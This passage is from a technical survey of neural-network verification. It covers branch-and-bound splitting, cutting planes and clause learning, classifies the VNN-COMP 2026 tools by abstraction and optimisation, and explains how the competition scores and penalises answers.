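Fully splitting one copy produces three parts, as in the table for property A, and lowers its bound from 3 to 2. The total bound is too high by 1 for every copy whose bound is still 3, so the verifier cannot settle any part until it has tightened the bounds of all ten copies in that part.

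| Copies fully split | Parts | Worst bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 30 |
| 1 | 3 | 29 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 5 | 243 | 25 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 22 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 20 |

Each time the worst bound falls by 1, the number of parts triples. A verifier that ran out of time after 6,561 parts would have settled none of them. Checking the copies separately would take only 30 parts, but plain branch and bound treats the sum as a single problem.

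The averages for real networks suggest something similar. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, BaBSR needed a median of 52 branches on the Base network but a mean of 63,474, because most questions were easy and a few produced enormous trees. It timed out on 5% of the questions. More computing power would help less than expected with the hard questions, because in the example above a machine three times as fast lowers the worst bound by only 1 more in the same time.

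### Cutting planes

A tighter relaxation can avoid the explosion. The cutting plane a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 from the previous section limits each copy's output to 2, so ten such constraints bound the total output by 20 without any splitting.

In GCP-CROWN (Zhang and colleagues), the mixed-integer solver, CPLEX, runs on the CPU with splitting turned off and only looks for cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch and bound and adds new cuts as they arrive. The cuts may combine neurons from any layers and may include the on/off variables δ of the mixed-integer encoding. The solver derives the cuts for the whole instance, so they remain valid in every part.

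A cut's weight in the bound plays the same role as β, and β-CROWN is the special case where the splits are the only extra constraints. Zhang and colleagues also changed the search order so that, when there are too many parts to process together, GCP-CROWN starts with the easiest and leaves the harder ones until stronger cuts are available. Many other verifiers start with the part that has the worst bound.

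The two papers on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN used the same set of 100 questions about the CIFAR-10 Base network, with a limit of one hour each. Their results give a rough idea of how much each device contributes:

| Verifier | Mean time | Mean branches | Timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, splits chosen by BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
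| β-CROWN, splits chosen by FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN (FSB and cuts) | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The means mostly reflect timeouts, which count as 3,600 seconds each. Three timeouts account for 108 seconds of the 118-second mean for β-CROWN with FSB, which averaged about 10.5 seconds on the other 97 questions. The comparison between BaBSR and FSB is the best controlled, because only the choice of neuron changed. The first row comes from a different program, and the 2022 paper repeats the 2021 figures for β-CROWN, so differences between machines may explain some of the gains.

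Cuts don't always shrink the tree. With cuts, the average number of branches on the Deep network rose from 41 to 111, though the mean time fell from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds. Cuts helped more on a harder benchmark, oval21, where GCP-CROWN proved 23 of 30 instances, compared with 11 for α,β-CROWN in the 2021 competition. A mixed-integer solver that received tight bounds from α-CROWN but did its own splitting proved 15, so neither the cuts nor the fast bounds alone explain the result.

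### Learning from closed parts

A closed part can also provide information about parts that are still open. Suppose a verifier has closed the part where neuron 1 is off, neuron 2 is on and neuron 3 is off. It then finds that the proof works without the assumption about neuron 1. Any counterexample must therefore have

neuron 2 off, or neuron 3 on.

Solvers for Boolean logic call such a statement a *conflict clause*. When the search later sets neuron 2 on in another branch, the clause forces neuron 3 on, so the verifier doesn't have to bound the case where neuron 3 is off. NeuralSAT, which proved the third-most properties in 2026, builds its search around this technique. It treats the state of each ReLU as a true-or-false variable and uses abstraction to check whether a combination of states can contain a counterexample.

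The same fact can be written as a cutting plane. With δ = 1 for on and δ = 0 for off, the clause becomes

δ₂ ≤ δ₃.

BICCOS, the other cutting-plane method in α,β-CROWN, learns inequalities of this kind from the parts it closes. It also tries to drop unnecessary assumptions, because a shorter clause rules out more of the search. Unlike a Boolean clause, the inequality can tighten a bound even when the relaxation gives δ₂ and δ₃ fractional values. These cuts may remove real runs of the network, but only runs that the verifier has already proved safe.

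### Refinement in abstraction-based tools

Abstraction-based tools also split problems, and usually call it *abstraction refinement*. For example, cutting a star set along z = 0 is a neuron split. nnenum first tries to finish with an over-approximation. If the result is too coarse, it splits at one neuron and tries again on each piece.

PyRAT can split inputs, and its ReCIPH heuristic uses the coefficients of a zonotope to estimate which input matters most. In the zonotope for the small network's output, the coefficient of x₁ is 1 and that of x₂ is 0, so this kind of rule would split x₁. That is the better choice for property A because it leads to fewer parts, as counted earlier.

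The refinement that CORA uses to narrow its search for counterexamples can sometimes replace splitting. For property A, it leaves only the quarter of the square where x₁ > 0.5. A new zonotope on that quarter gives a bound of 2.4, which proves the property with two bounds instead of five. Refinement needs fewer bounds here because it discards inputs already shown to be safe, whereas an input split has to bound both halves. When the abstraction is too loose to exclude any more inputs, refinement stops making progress and CORA has to split.

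### Curved functions and feedback loops

A verifier can also split a sigmoid, which has no on and off states, by cutting its input range at some point and using separate lines on each side. For inputs between −2 and 2, cutting at 0 reduces the zonotope rule's error from 0.171 to 0.085 on each half. No number of cuts makes a sigmoid exactly linear, so the guarantee of finishing that holds for ReLU splits no longer applies. The verifier must also choose where to cut, as well as which neuron to split. GenBaB extends α,β-CROWN's branch and bound to functions like the sigmoid, including those with several inputs, such as the products in attention layers.

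*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies splitting to networks that control a moving system. The network's output changes the state of the system, and the new state becomes the next input. The paper's algorithm, CLIPPER, unrolls this loop over a fixed number of time steps into a single graph that contains both the network and the equations of motion. It can split either a neuron in the controller or a coordinate of the state at some time step. Splitting a coordinate tightens the bounds on every equation that uses it. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the two halves together never give a looser enclosure than the original if the slopes of the bounding lines stay the same.

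### Splitting the difference between two runs

For properties that compare two runs of a network, a verifier can split on how the runs differ. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, do this for global robustness. Let z₁ and z₁′ be the inputs to the same ReLU in the two runs, and let Δ = z₁ − z₁′ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The difference between the two ReLU outputs then lies between

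(Δ − 0.2)/2 and (Δ + 0.2)/2.

At Δ = 0 this allows an output difference anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, although equal inputs must give equal outputs. The tool SABRE splits the problem into the cases Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0. If Δ ≥ 0, the output difference lies between 0 and Δ, a bound that is exact at Δ = 0 and tighter elsewhere. But the difference is not a linear function of Δ, because it also depends on whether each ReLU is on. SABRE is therefore incomplete, even if it splits every such difference.

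Fukuda and colleagues compared it with two methods that split individual neurons. The table shows how many questions each approach proved after an initial bound without splitting had failed:

| Benchmark | SABRE | Individual neurons (better of two methods) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 8 |
| Traffic signs | 33 | 24 |
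| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 31 |

When SABRE chose the differences at random instead of by estimated benefit, its ACAS Xu count fell from 67 to 44. The random version still beat both methods that split individual neurons, so most of SABRE's advantage on ACAS Xu comes from splitting differences rather than from how it chooses them.

The CIFAR-10 result depends on how far apart the two inputs may be. When each pixel could differ by at most 1/256, SABRE proved 5 questions and the other methods proved 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE proved 8 and the others 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's weak results at small distances to the CIFAR-10 network's many unstable neurons, because each split then tightens the final bound only slightly.

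## Which tools use abstraction, which use optimisation, and which use both

A finished verifier is hard to label as abstraction-based or optimisation-based, because its parts can come from different families. It helps to ask about the parts separately:

1. How does it search for counterexamples?
2. How does it bound the outputs?
3. What does it split when the bounds are too loose?
4. Does it call an exact solver, meaning one that finds the true optimum of a linear or mixed-integer program?

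Each tool's label depends on the second and fourth answers. A tool uses abstraction if the sets or bounds it carries through the layers stay valid for any property it checks afterwards. It uses optimisation if it adjusts its bounds to fit a particular property, for example by tuning slopes, or if it solves linear or mixed-integer programs. Linear bound propagation with fixed slopes counts as abstraction here, because DeepPoly and CROWN compute the same numbers. The attack does not affect the label, since tools from both families need one.

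nnenum, for example, carries zonotopes and star sets through the network, which is abstraction. It also solves linear programs to find a neuron's range, which is optimisation, so it uses both.

The table covers the 13 tools from 2026 and four older ones. ERAN and MN-BaB come from ETH Zurich and VeriNet from Imperial College London, and all three took part in early competitions. A dash under "Attack" means the developers named no attack method in their description, although every tool with a dash found counterexamples.

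| Tool | Attack | Bounds | Splits | Exact solver | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRAT | — | several kinds of zonotope | inputs or neurons | none named | abstraction |
| CORA | search in a shrinking enclosure of the unsafe inputs | zonotopes | inputs and neurons together | none named | abstraction |
| Agate | simple adversarial attack | intervals | inputs | no | abstraction |
| nnenum | — | zonotopes, linear bounds, star sets | neurons | linear | both |
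| NNV | sampling | star sets, zonotopes | neurons | linear | both |
| n2v | PGD | boxes, zonotopes, star sets | neurons | linear | both |
| α,β-CROWN | PGD | linear bounds with tuned slopes, cutting planes | inputs or neurons | mixed-integer, on some problems | both |
| Bright | — | linear bounds with tuned slopes | user can change the rule | mixed-integer, on some parts | both |
| SuperSimple | PGD | linear bounds, then tuned slopes | nothing | no | both |
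| NeuralSAT | — | abstraction of the network | neurons | linear | both |
| ACT | random search, fuzzing | abstraction of the network | yes, kind not specified | optional | both |
| Vibecheck | — | linear bounds with tuned slopes, zonotopes, star sets | yes, kind not specified | mixed-integer | both |
| SobolBox | sampling, swarm and local search | none that are certain | nothing | no | search only |
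| *Marabou* | search for values that satisfy every constraint | DeepPoly | neurons or inputs | its own, based on simplex | both |
| *ERAN* | solutions from the exact solver | zonotopes, DeepPoly, multi-neuron constraints | inputs, on small networks | linear and mixed-integer | both |
| *MN-BaB* | PGD | linear bounds with multi-neuron constraints | neurons | not needed for its bounds | both |
| *VeriNet* | gradient search | linear bounds | neurons | linear | both |

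Nine of the 13 tools from 2026 use both abstraction and optimisation. PyRAT, CORA and Agate prove properties by abstraction alone, and SobolBox does not prove properties. No tool relies on optimisation alone, because even a mixed-integer encoding needs bounds on the hidden neurons. The quickest way to get them is to pass bounds through the layers, which is a form of abstraction.

The number of tools in the "both" group depends somewhat on the classification rule. If all linear bound propagation counts as optimisation, α,β-CROWN, Bright and SuperSimple leave the group and six tools remain. PyRAT could arguably join the group, because its developers have worked on constrained zonotopes, and finding a neuron's exact range in a constrained zonotope requires solving a linear program.

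The table also lists all the methods a tool contains, though the tool may not run all of them on a given instance. PyRAT and NNV choose their methods according to the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. The same tool can therefore be almost purely abstraction-based on one benchmark and rely on a solver on another.

### Hardware, licences and supported networks

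Teams in 2026 could choose between cloud machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a 24-gigabyte GPU and 32 virtual processor cores, and the other three ran on one with 64 cores and no GPU. The details below come from the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected. Where developers did not list layer types, the last column gives the benchmarks they entered, though the tool may not have solved any of them.

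| Tool | Machine | Licence needed | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRAT | GPU | CEA licence, free for academic research | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
| CORA | GPU | MATLAB | entered 19 benchmarks, some with sigmoids |
| Agate | GPU | none | most common ONNX operations, except those whose output shape depends on the input |
| nnenum | CPU | none (Gurobi optional) | ReLU networks with any linear layer, some residual connections |
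| NNV | GPU | MATLAB | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, graph and segmentation networks, neural differential equations |
| n2v | GPU | none | entered all benchmarks |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | Gurobi, for some benchmarks | convolutional, pooling, residual, recurrent, transformer; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions |
| Bright | GPU | Gurobi | fully connected and convolutional, ReLU only |
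| SuperSimple | CPU | none | entered all benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | Gurobi | entered all regular-track benchmarks |
| ACT | GPU | Gurobi optional | entered 14 benchmarks, including vision transformers |
| Vibecheck | GPU | Gurobi | entered all benchmarks |
| SobolBox | CPU | none | any network, up to 21,201 inputs |

Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. A tool that needs it can still be open source, as NeuralSAT is.

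### Tools from the abstraction tradition

**PyRAT** comes from the program-analysis tradition described earlier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes the PyRAT developers' claim that the tool is sound and, for ReLU networks, complete. PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, where it uses the GPU to bound many parts quickly.

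PyRAT's developers also claim floating-point soundness, which means that the bounds stay valid despite rounding. In 2025 they made this claim without qualification and ran PyRAT on the machine without a GPU. In 2026 they switched to the GPU machine and limited the claim to CPU computations, so the fast configuration may lack this guarantee.

Matthias Althoff introduced **CORA** in 2015, before VNN-COMP began, as a toolbox for *reachability analysis*, which computes all the states that a physical system can reach. It can check a network on its own, as VNN-COMP does, or as the controller of a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance from the one ahead. Checking a controller requires a set that contains every state the system can reach after one time step, because the next step starts from that set. CORA can also train robust networks.

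**nnenum**, from Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University, began with star sets and later added methods from the other family. By 2025 its developers had added preliminary support for bounding each neuron with one lower and one upper line, as DeepPoly and CROWN do, and an option to replace the free linear-programming solver GLPK with Gurobi. The 2026 changes were mostly practical, including lower memory use for convolutional layers and support for some residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer.

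**NNV** has a wider scope than most of the other tools. According to its developers, it handles classifiers, networks that label every pixel of an image, networks that work on graphs, and networks defined by differential equations. It can also consider small changes to the weights instead of the inputs. Its main drawback for many users is probably that it runs in MATLAB. The same group at Vanderbilt University wrote **n2v** in Python, with direct support for PyTorch, to make it easier for machine-learning researchers to adopt. n2v first entered VNN-COMP in 2026.

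**Agate** is an early prototype by David Shriver, who entered without an institutional affiliation. It merges the network and the property into a single model. For property B (y ≤ 1.9), such a model could compute y − 1.9, and the property would be violated if this output could be positive. Agate runs the attack and computes interval bounds on this model in parallel, whereas most other tools finish attacking before they start on a proof.

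### Tools from the optimisation tradition

A team led by Xiangru Zhong and Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops **α,β-CROWN**. It includes several methods introduced in earlier sections: CROWN's lines, the tuned slopes α, the multipliers β for splits, and two kinds of cutting plane. The table lists many layers for it because its underlying library, auto_LiRPA, accepts general computation graphs. Calculations can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

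In 2025 the team added Clip-and-Verify, a method that discards regions which cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the bounds on hidden neurons. They reported that it reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

On property A (y ≤ 2.5), clipping works much like CORA's refinement. The first linear bound, y ≤ x₁ + 2, proves the property on the same three quarters of the square. New linear bounds computed on the remaining quarter then prove it there without a split.

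**Bright**, by Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva at the University of Kent, builds on the same bounding techniques. Its developers want a research tool in which others can easily replace the splitting rule or decide when to pass a part to a mixed-integer solver. It is still under development, and it entered only 11 benchmarks because it supports just two layer types and ReLU.

**Marabou** did not take part in 2026 but remains the main example of a verifier built around an exact solver. It also uses abstraction, since the bounds that help its solver come from DeepPoly, an abstract domain. Marabou can produce a proof for an unsat answer. The proof lists weights for the linear constraints, much like the dual weights behind linear bounds, but the weighted sum is a plainly false statement such as 0 ≥ 1. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such weights exist whenever linear constraints contradict each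 other. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a separate, certified program that checks Marabou's proofs.

### NeuralSAT and ACT

**NeuralSAT** uses the DPLL(T) design, as do general-purpose logic solvers such as Z3. It learns clauses from the parts of the search it has closed. One component searches over the on/off states of the ReLUs without doing any arithmetic. The other, the *theory solver*, checks each proposed combination against the network.

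Neither family describes NeuralSAT's design well, because its search comes from Boolean logic, its theory solver relies on abstraction, and Gurobi handles the linear programs. Its developers, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen (George Mason University, *George Mason’s ROARS lab retains its ranking as a leader*, 2025), say that it needs no parameter tuning, which is unusual in a competition where many teams adjust their settings to each benchmark. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of the code, so the tool may not have changed between the two competitions, unless the listing is out of date.

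**ACT**, by Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui at the University of New South Wales, separates generating constraints from solving them, so the same abstraction works with or without Gurobi. Its search draws on BMiner, which skips levels of the tree, and on Monte Carlo tree search, best known for its use in game-playing programs.

ACT also checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs and confirming that the results fall inside them. For example, if a programming error led ACT to conclude that the small network's output never exceeds 1.7, the input (0.9, 0) would expose the error because it gives 1.8. This testing can reveal a faulty bound but cannot show that all the bounds are right.

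### Vibecheck, a verifier written by an AI model

**Vibecheck** came second in 2026, behind α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", which usually means that a person tells an AI model what a program should do and lets the model write the code, often without reading much of it. Bak described the process in a July 2026 blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*.

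The tool combines nearly everything in the classification table: linear bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and slopes tuned in the style of α-CROWN. A branch-and-bound solver on the GPU handles the splitting. Wehbe and Bak suggest novelty only for this solver, which they call "maybe new". They claim high performance but, unlike PyRAT's developers, make no claim about floating-point soundness in their competition entry.

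The competition provides an outside check on Vibecheck's answers, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results among the 3,108 it gave. This is strong evidence that the 1,161 counterexamples are correct, because the organisers ran the network on each one. The evidence is weaker for the 1,947 unsat answers, which count as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A wrong unsat answer would otherwise go unnoticed, which matters more than usual if nobody has read all of the code.

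Verification suits this kind of programming in some ways. Researchers had already published nearly all the algorithms, and other teams had released working implementations. The benchmarks and results of earlier competitions are also public, so developers can test a new verifier by comparing its answers with those of established tools on thousands of instances.

Bak was also far from a beginner. Stony Brook University's *Stanley Bak*, his profile page, gives his post as associate professor and lists neural-network verification among his interests, and he had written nnenum years earlier. Vibecheck is therefore evidence of what an expert can build with a coding agent, not of what anyone could. (He also helps run the competition. VNN-COMP lists him and Taylor Johnson, whose group develops NNV and n2v, as general chairs, so four of the 13 tools came from the chairs' own groups.)

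Wehbe and Bak already had a star-set tool, nnenum, but Vibecheck solved more than twice as many instances. Its success shows that the methods can be combined without much difficulty, but the gain doesn't measure the value of combining them, because the two programs differ in many other ways, including the hardware they ran on.

### Unsat answers that are not proofs

Three of the 2026 tools can return unsat without bounding the network's output for every allowed input. Two of them, NNV and n2v, do this when they use *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that scales to networks too large for their set computations but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

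In its simplest form, the method runs the network on 999 random inputs and records the largest output. With one more random input, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to produce the largest output, so the new output has at least a 99.9% chance of not exceeding the recorded maximum. This holds for any network, however large, because the argument doesn't depend on the network's internals.

But a property can pass this test and still be false. The small network's output reaches 2, so the claim y ≤ 1.999 is false, though only about 0.025% of the square violates it. There is a 78% chance that none of the 999 random inputs falls in that region. The method would then report that a new random input satisfies the claim with at least 99.9% probability. That statement is correct, but the property holds only if every input satisfies the claim.

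The difference is greatest for adversarial robustness, because an attacker does not choose pixels at random. A probabilistic answer can be useful when inputs vary at random, for example because of sensor noise, but it offers little protection against someone who is looking for the exception.

The unsat totals for 2026 do not separate these answers from proofs, so the totals for NNV and n2v may include some. NNV's choice of machine suggests that its developers planned to use conformal prediction, the only part of NNV that runs on a GPU. They chose a machine with a GPU even though the other machine had twice as many processor cores for star sets.

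**SobolBox** bases its unsat answers on the range of outputs that its search reached, and attaches no probability to them. Das calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. For benchmarks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search that never returns unsat, because a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere. The same limitation seems to apply to its ordinary mode.

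### What the labels describe

The labels "abstraction-based" and "optimisation-based" now reflect a tool's origins more than what it computes. The distinction made sense when each group had one main technique, but the groups have since borrowed from each other. The ETH Zurich group that developed DeepZ and DeepPoly later built MN-BaB, which tunes multipliers on a GPU much as β-CROWN does. Marabou's developers started with an exact solver and added an abstract domain. CORA and α,β-CROWN now use the same reasoning to shrink the input region.

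Tools from the abstraction tradition produce sets, which are useful when the set itself is the desired result. For example, NNV can draw the complete set of counterexamples, and CORA can follow a vehicle's possible positions over time. Tuned linear bounds tend to be strongest when the verifier has a single property to prove, although CLIPPER also uses linear bounds to verify control systems.

The answers to the four questions are more useful than the label for choosing a tool. For example, they show whether a verifier can finish on a property that holds with no margin, and whether it will have to wait for a solver on the CPU.

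## How VNN-COMP runs and scores the tools

VNN-COMP tests each verifier as a complete program, regardless of which methods it combines. A tool's rank depends mainly on how many instances it solves, but also on which other tools compete, how the instances are grouped into benchmarks and how large the penalty is for wrong answers.

### From the call to the results

Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the 2026 edition on 21 February with this schedule:

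- 2 April: online meeting to start the discussion of the rules
- 1 May: final rules
- 8 May: deadline for new benchmarks
- 29 May: vote on the benchmarks
- 30 June: teams finalise their scripts and the organisers start running the tools
- 24–25 July: results at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon

The middle of the schedule slipped. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark discussion lasted into June, teams submitted their tools by mid-July, and the organisers presented the results on 24 July.

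People can propose a benchmark without entering a tool. The proposer supplies the networks, the properties and a time limit for each instance. The limits in one benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, so proposers have to choose between many short instances and a few long ones. The sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP has 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, while the traffic-sign benchmark has 45 of up to 480 seconds. (Two benchmarks in 2026 exceeded the cap anyway: the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf had a total of 11.5 hours, and LinearizeNN, which concerns an aircraft-taxiing controller, had 15.)

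The teams that enter tools then vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark joins the *regular* track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the *extended* track if it gets at least one vote but fewer than half. Each track has its own ranking. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245 instances. A tool's "place" normally refers to the regular track.

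Each team chooses one of three equally priced types of Amazon cloud machine:

| Processor cores (virtual) | Memory | GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 61 GB | 16 GB |
| 32 | 128 GB | 24 GB |
| 64 | 256 GB | none |

Equal cost is not the same as equal computing power, and a team whose method cannot use a GPU gets more processor cores instead.

Teams also write the scripts that install their tool and run it on an instance. They choose all the settings, and in 2025 they had to do so before the organisers published the final test sets, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The tool restarts for every instance. Some tools take several seconds to start, so the organisers time each one on tiny networks and adjust its time limits accordingly. The measured overhead in 2026 ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Without the adjustment, ACT would have lost more than half of its 20 seconds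 on every safeNLP instance.

A tool that reached the time limit on every instance in both tracks would run for 147.5 hours. At about three dollars an hour, the price Brix and colleagues give for 2022, this would cost around $440. In 2026 SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, the company behind MATLAB, paid for the computation. The organisers have released their evaluation platform as open source, partly so that teams can do trial runs on their own servers.

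### A new language for properties

The largest change in 2026 was version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the format for properties. Version 1.0 had no precisely defined syntax and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own reader, and the readers differed slightly in what they accepted.

Version 1.0 also could not express some simple properties. In the small network from earlier sections, the output y is always at least 2x₁. This property compares an output with an input, and version 1.0 had no way to write that down. The usual workaround was to change the network. One could add a connection that carries x₁ past the ReLUs, then a final layer that computes

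y′ = y − 2x₁,

and ask whether y′ is ever negative. The proposers of LinearizeNN did essentially this. The proposers of ml4acopf had a harder case, because their properties involve sines and cosines. They built the formulas into the network, so a tool has to handle trigonometric functions even though the original network only has ReLUs.

Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and supports nonlinear operations. Its developers supply parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. In 2026, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions, so tools could fall back on version 1.0 if they could not process something in version 2.0. Four of the six extended benchmarks came only in version 2.0. Two to five tools have recorded results on each of those four. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 from 2027.

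### How the rules changed

The table covers every edition except 2023.

| Year | Teams | Benchmarks | First | Second | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | no ranking | no ranking | first edition, each team on its own hardware |
| 2021 | 12 | 8 | α,β-CROWN | VeriNet | shared file formats, equal-cost machines, points and penalties |
| 2022 | 11 | 12 | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | automatic testing, counterexample required for sat |
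| 2024 | 8 | 12 regular, 8 extended | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | two tracks, no bonus for speed |
| 2025 | 8 (one withdrew) | 16 regular, 9 extended | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | teams can publish short papers on their entries |
| 2026 | 11 (13 tools) | 24 regular, 6 extended | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | VNN-LIB 2.0, stricter checks on counterexamples |

In 2020 the teams' machines had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, so the tools' running times were not comparable. The 2021 rules fixed this but introduced other problems. When tools disagreed about an instance, the majority answer counted as correct, so the only tool to find a rare counterexample could be outvoted and lose points. Whether ERAN or OVAL, a tool from the University of Oxford, came third depended on how the organisers counted votes and measured startup time.

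Since 2022, a tool that answers sat has had to provide a valid counterexample, or its answer counts as wrong. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered unsat is wrong.

The 2021 rules also awarded 1 point instead of 10 for an instance if a simple attack could find a counterexample. The 2022 rules dropped this distinction, which made a good attack much more valuable. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits an instance, scored 76.2 out of 100 on safeNLP in 2026, and 80% of its correct answers there were counterexamples.

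The penalty for a wrong answer rose from 100 to 150 points after 2022. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports the first edition with two tracks and no speed bonus. NeuralSAT came last of eight that year and second a year later. α,β-CROWN won every ranked edition in the table, each time with a different tool in second place.

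### From answers to a ranking

The score in 2026 works as follows:

1. A correct answer, whether sat or unsat, earns 10 points. A wrong one costs 150. Unknown, a timeout or a crash earns nothing.
2. A tool's points on a benchmark are added up. Call the total P.
3. The highest total that any tool reached on that benchmark is P_best. The tool's benchmark score is 100 × P / P_best, or zero if P is negative.
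4. The overall score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the maximum in the regular track was 2,400.

One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones. If a tool would give a correct answer with probability p, answering beats "unknown" only when

10p > 150(1 − p),

which means that p has to exceed 93.75%. A wrong unsat answer is less risky in practice, because it can go unnoticed.

The third step gives every benchmark the same weight, whatever its size. Cersyve, a benchmark about safety certificates for control systems, has 12 instances, so solving one more adds up to 8.3 points to the overall score, compared with about 0.09 for one more safeNLP instance. Without this step, safeNLP would account for almost a third of the available points, and the ranking would mostly reflect performance on its short-sentence classification tasks.

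A tool scores 100 on a benchmark if no other tool did better, even if it left some instances unsolved. For example, on a benchmark of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN scored 100 by solving 38 of the 60 instances.

The scale therefore depends on who enters. The clearest case is the vision-transformer benchmark, vit_2023. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, and no other tool came close. The last column shows what the scores would have been if ACT had not taken part:

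| Tool | Properties reported as proved | Score | Score without ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACT | 200 | 100.0 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 111 | 55.5 | 90.2 |
| PyRAT | 70 | 35.0 | 56.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 | 31.5 | 51.2 |
| n2v | 20 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

α,β-CROWN lost 38.5 points although its own answers would have been the same. This was its largest loss on any benchmark, and it would have scored about 2,382 overall without it. (Whether ACT's 200 proofs are correct is a separate question.)

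Without ACT, which came tenth, the other tools would have finished in the same order, but α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck on this benchmark would have been 9.8 points instead of 6.0. In a closer contest, a low-ranked tool could change which of two others wins.

### What the penalties do

A few penalties can reduce a tool's score on a benchmark to zero. SobolBox answered 19 of the 21 instances correctly on cGAN, a benchmark of image-generating networks. The other two answers counted as wrong, so it had 190 − 300 = −110 points and a score of zero. On cersyve, a single 150-point penalty is enough, because even 11 correct answers earn only 110 points.

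On a large benchmark a tool can absorb more of them. nnenum's 54 penalties on safeNLP reduced its score from 77.9 to 2.9. NeuralSAT had 86 there, and eight more on SoundnessBench:

| Benchmark | Correct answers | Penalties | Points | Points without penalties | Best tool's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| safeNLP | 963 | 86 | 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 | 9,630 | 10,800 |
| SoundnessBench | 27 | 8 | 270 − 1,200 = −930 | 270 | 530 |

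NeuralSAT scored zero on both. If the penalised answers had earned nothing instead, it would have scored 9,630 / 10,800 = 89.2% on safeNLP and 270 / 530 = 50.9% on SoundnessBench. Adding these to its actual total gives

1,725.5 + 89.2 + 50.9 = 1,865.6.

PyRAT came third with 1,813.6, but NeuralSAT would have taken that place without its penalties. The penalties do not show how many of NeuralSAT's answers were wrong, since a missing or invalid counterexample gets the same penalty.

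A benchmark score cannot fall below zero, so a tool with a fault that affects only one benchmark loses at most 100 points. NeuralSAT's first 65 penalties on safeNLP were enough to bring its score there to zero, and the other 21 did not affect its rank. Agate's corrupted counterexamples affected nearly all of its benchmarks, so it finished with zero overall.

### Speed, breadth and strength

Speed has little direct effect on the ranking, although Ladner and colleagues describe the goal of the competition as comparing tools "in terms of scalability and speed". On the first ACAS Xu instance in their list, PyRAT needed 2.06 seconds and NNV needed 98.3, but both earned 10 points because a faster tool gains an advantage only when a slower one runs out of time.

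Under the time limits, a tool also has nothing to lose by working on a hopeless instance until time runs out, as Brix and colleagues point out. A user with thousands of instances to check and a fixed budget would prefer a tool that gives up early. Many of these instances would probably involve the same network, so the tool could load it once and reuse parts of earlier proofs. In the competition, the tool restarts for each instance, so it has to reload the network and can't reuse earlier work.

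A tool's rank also depends on both how well it works and how many kinds of network it supports. Bright entered 11 benchmarks in 2026 and came seventh with 1,000.5 points, an average of 91 per benchmark. PyRAT has results on all 24 and averaged 76, but it scored about 995 on Bright's 11 benchmarks. Bright's developers entered the benchmarks it was built to handle, so its higher average does not make it the better verifier in general. But someone with a fully connected or convolutional ReLU network could reasonably try Bright before PyRAT.

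Brix and colleagues think the advantage for broad support is useful because it encourages methods that are easy to apply to new problems, but they suspect it also discourages new teams. In 2022, teams registered 18 tools but submitted only 11.

### Tuning for each benchmark

A tool's settings can change its results considerably. The rules for the first ranked editions explicitly let teams tune their tool for each benchmark. In 2022, teams could in practice also tune it for each network, by having the tool identify the network from its statistics.

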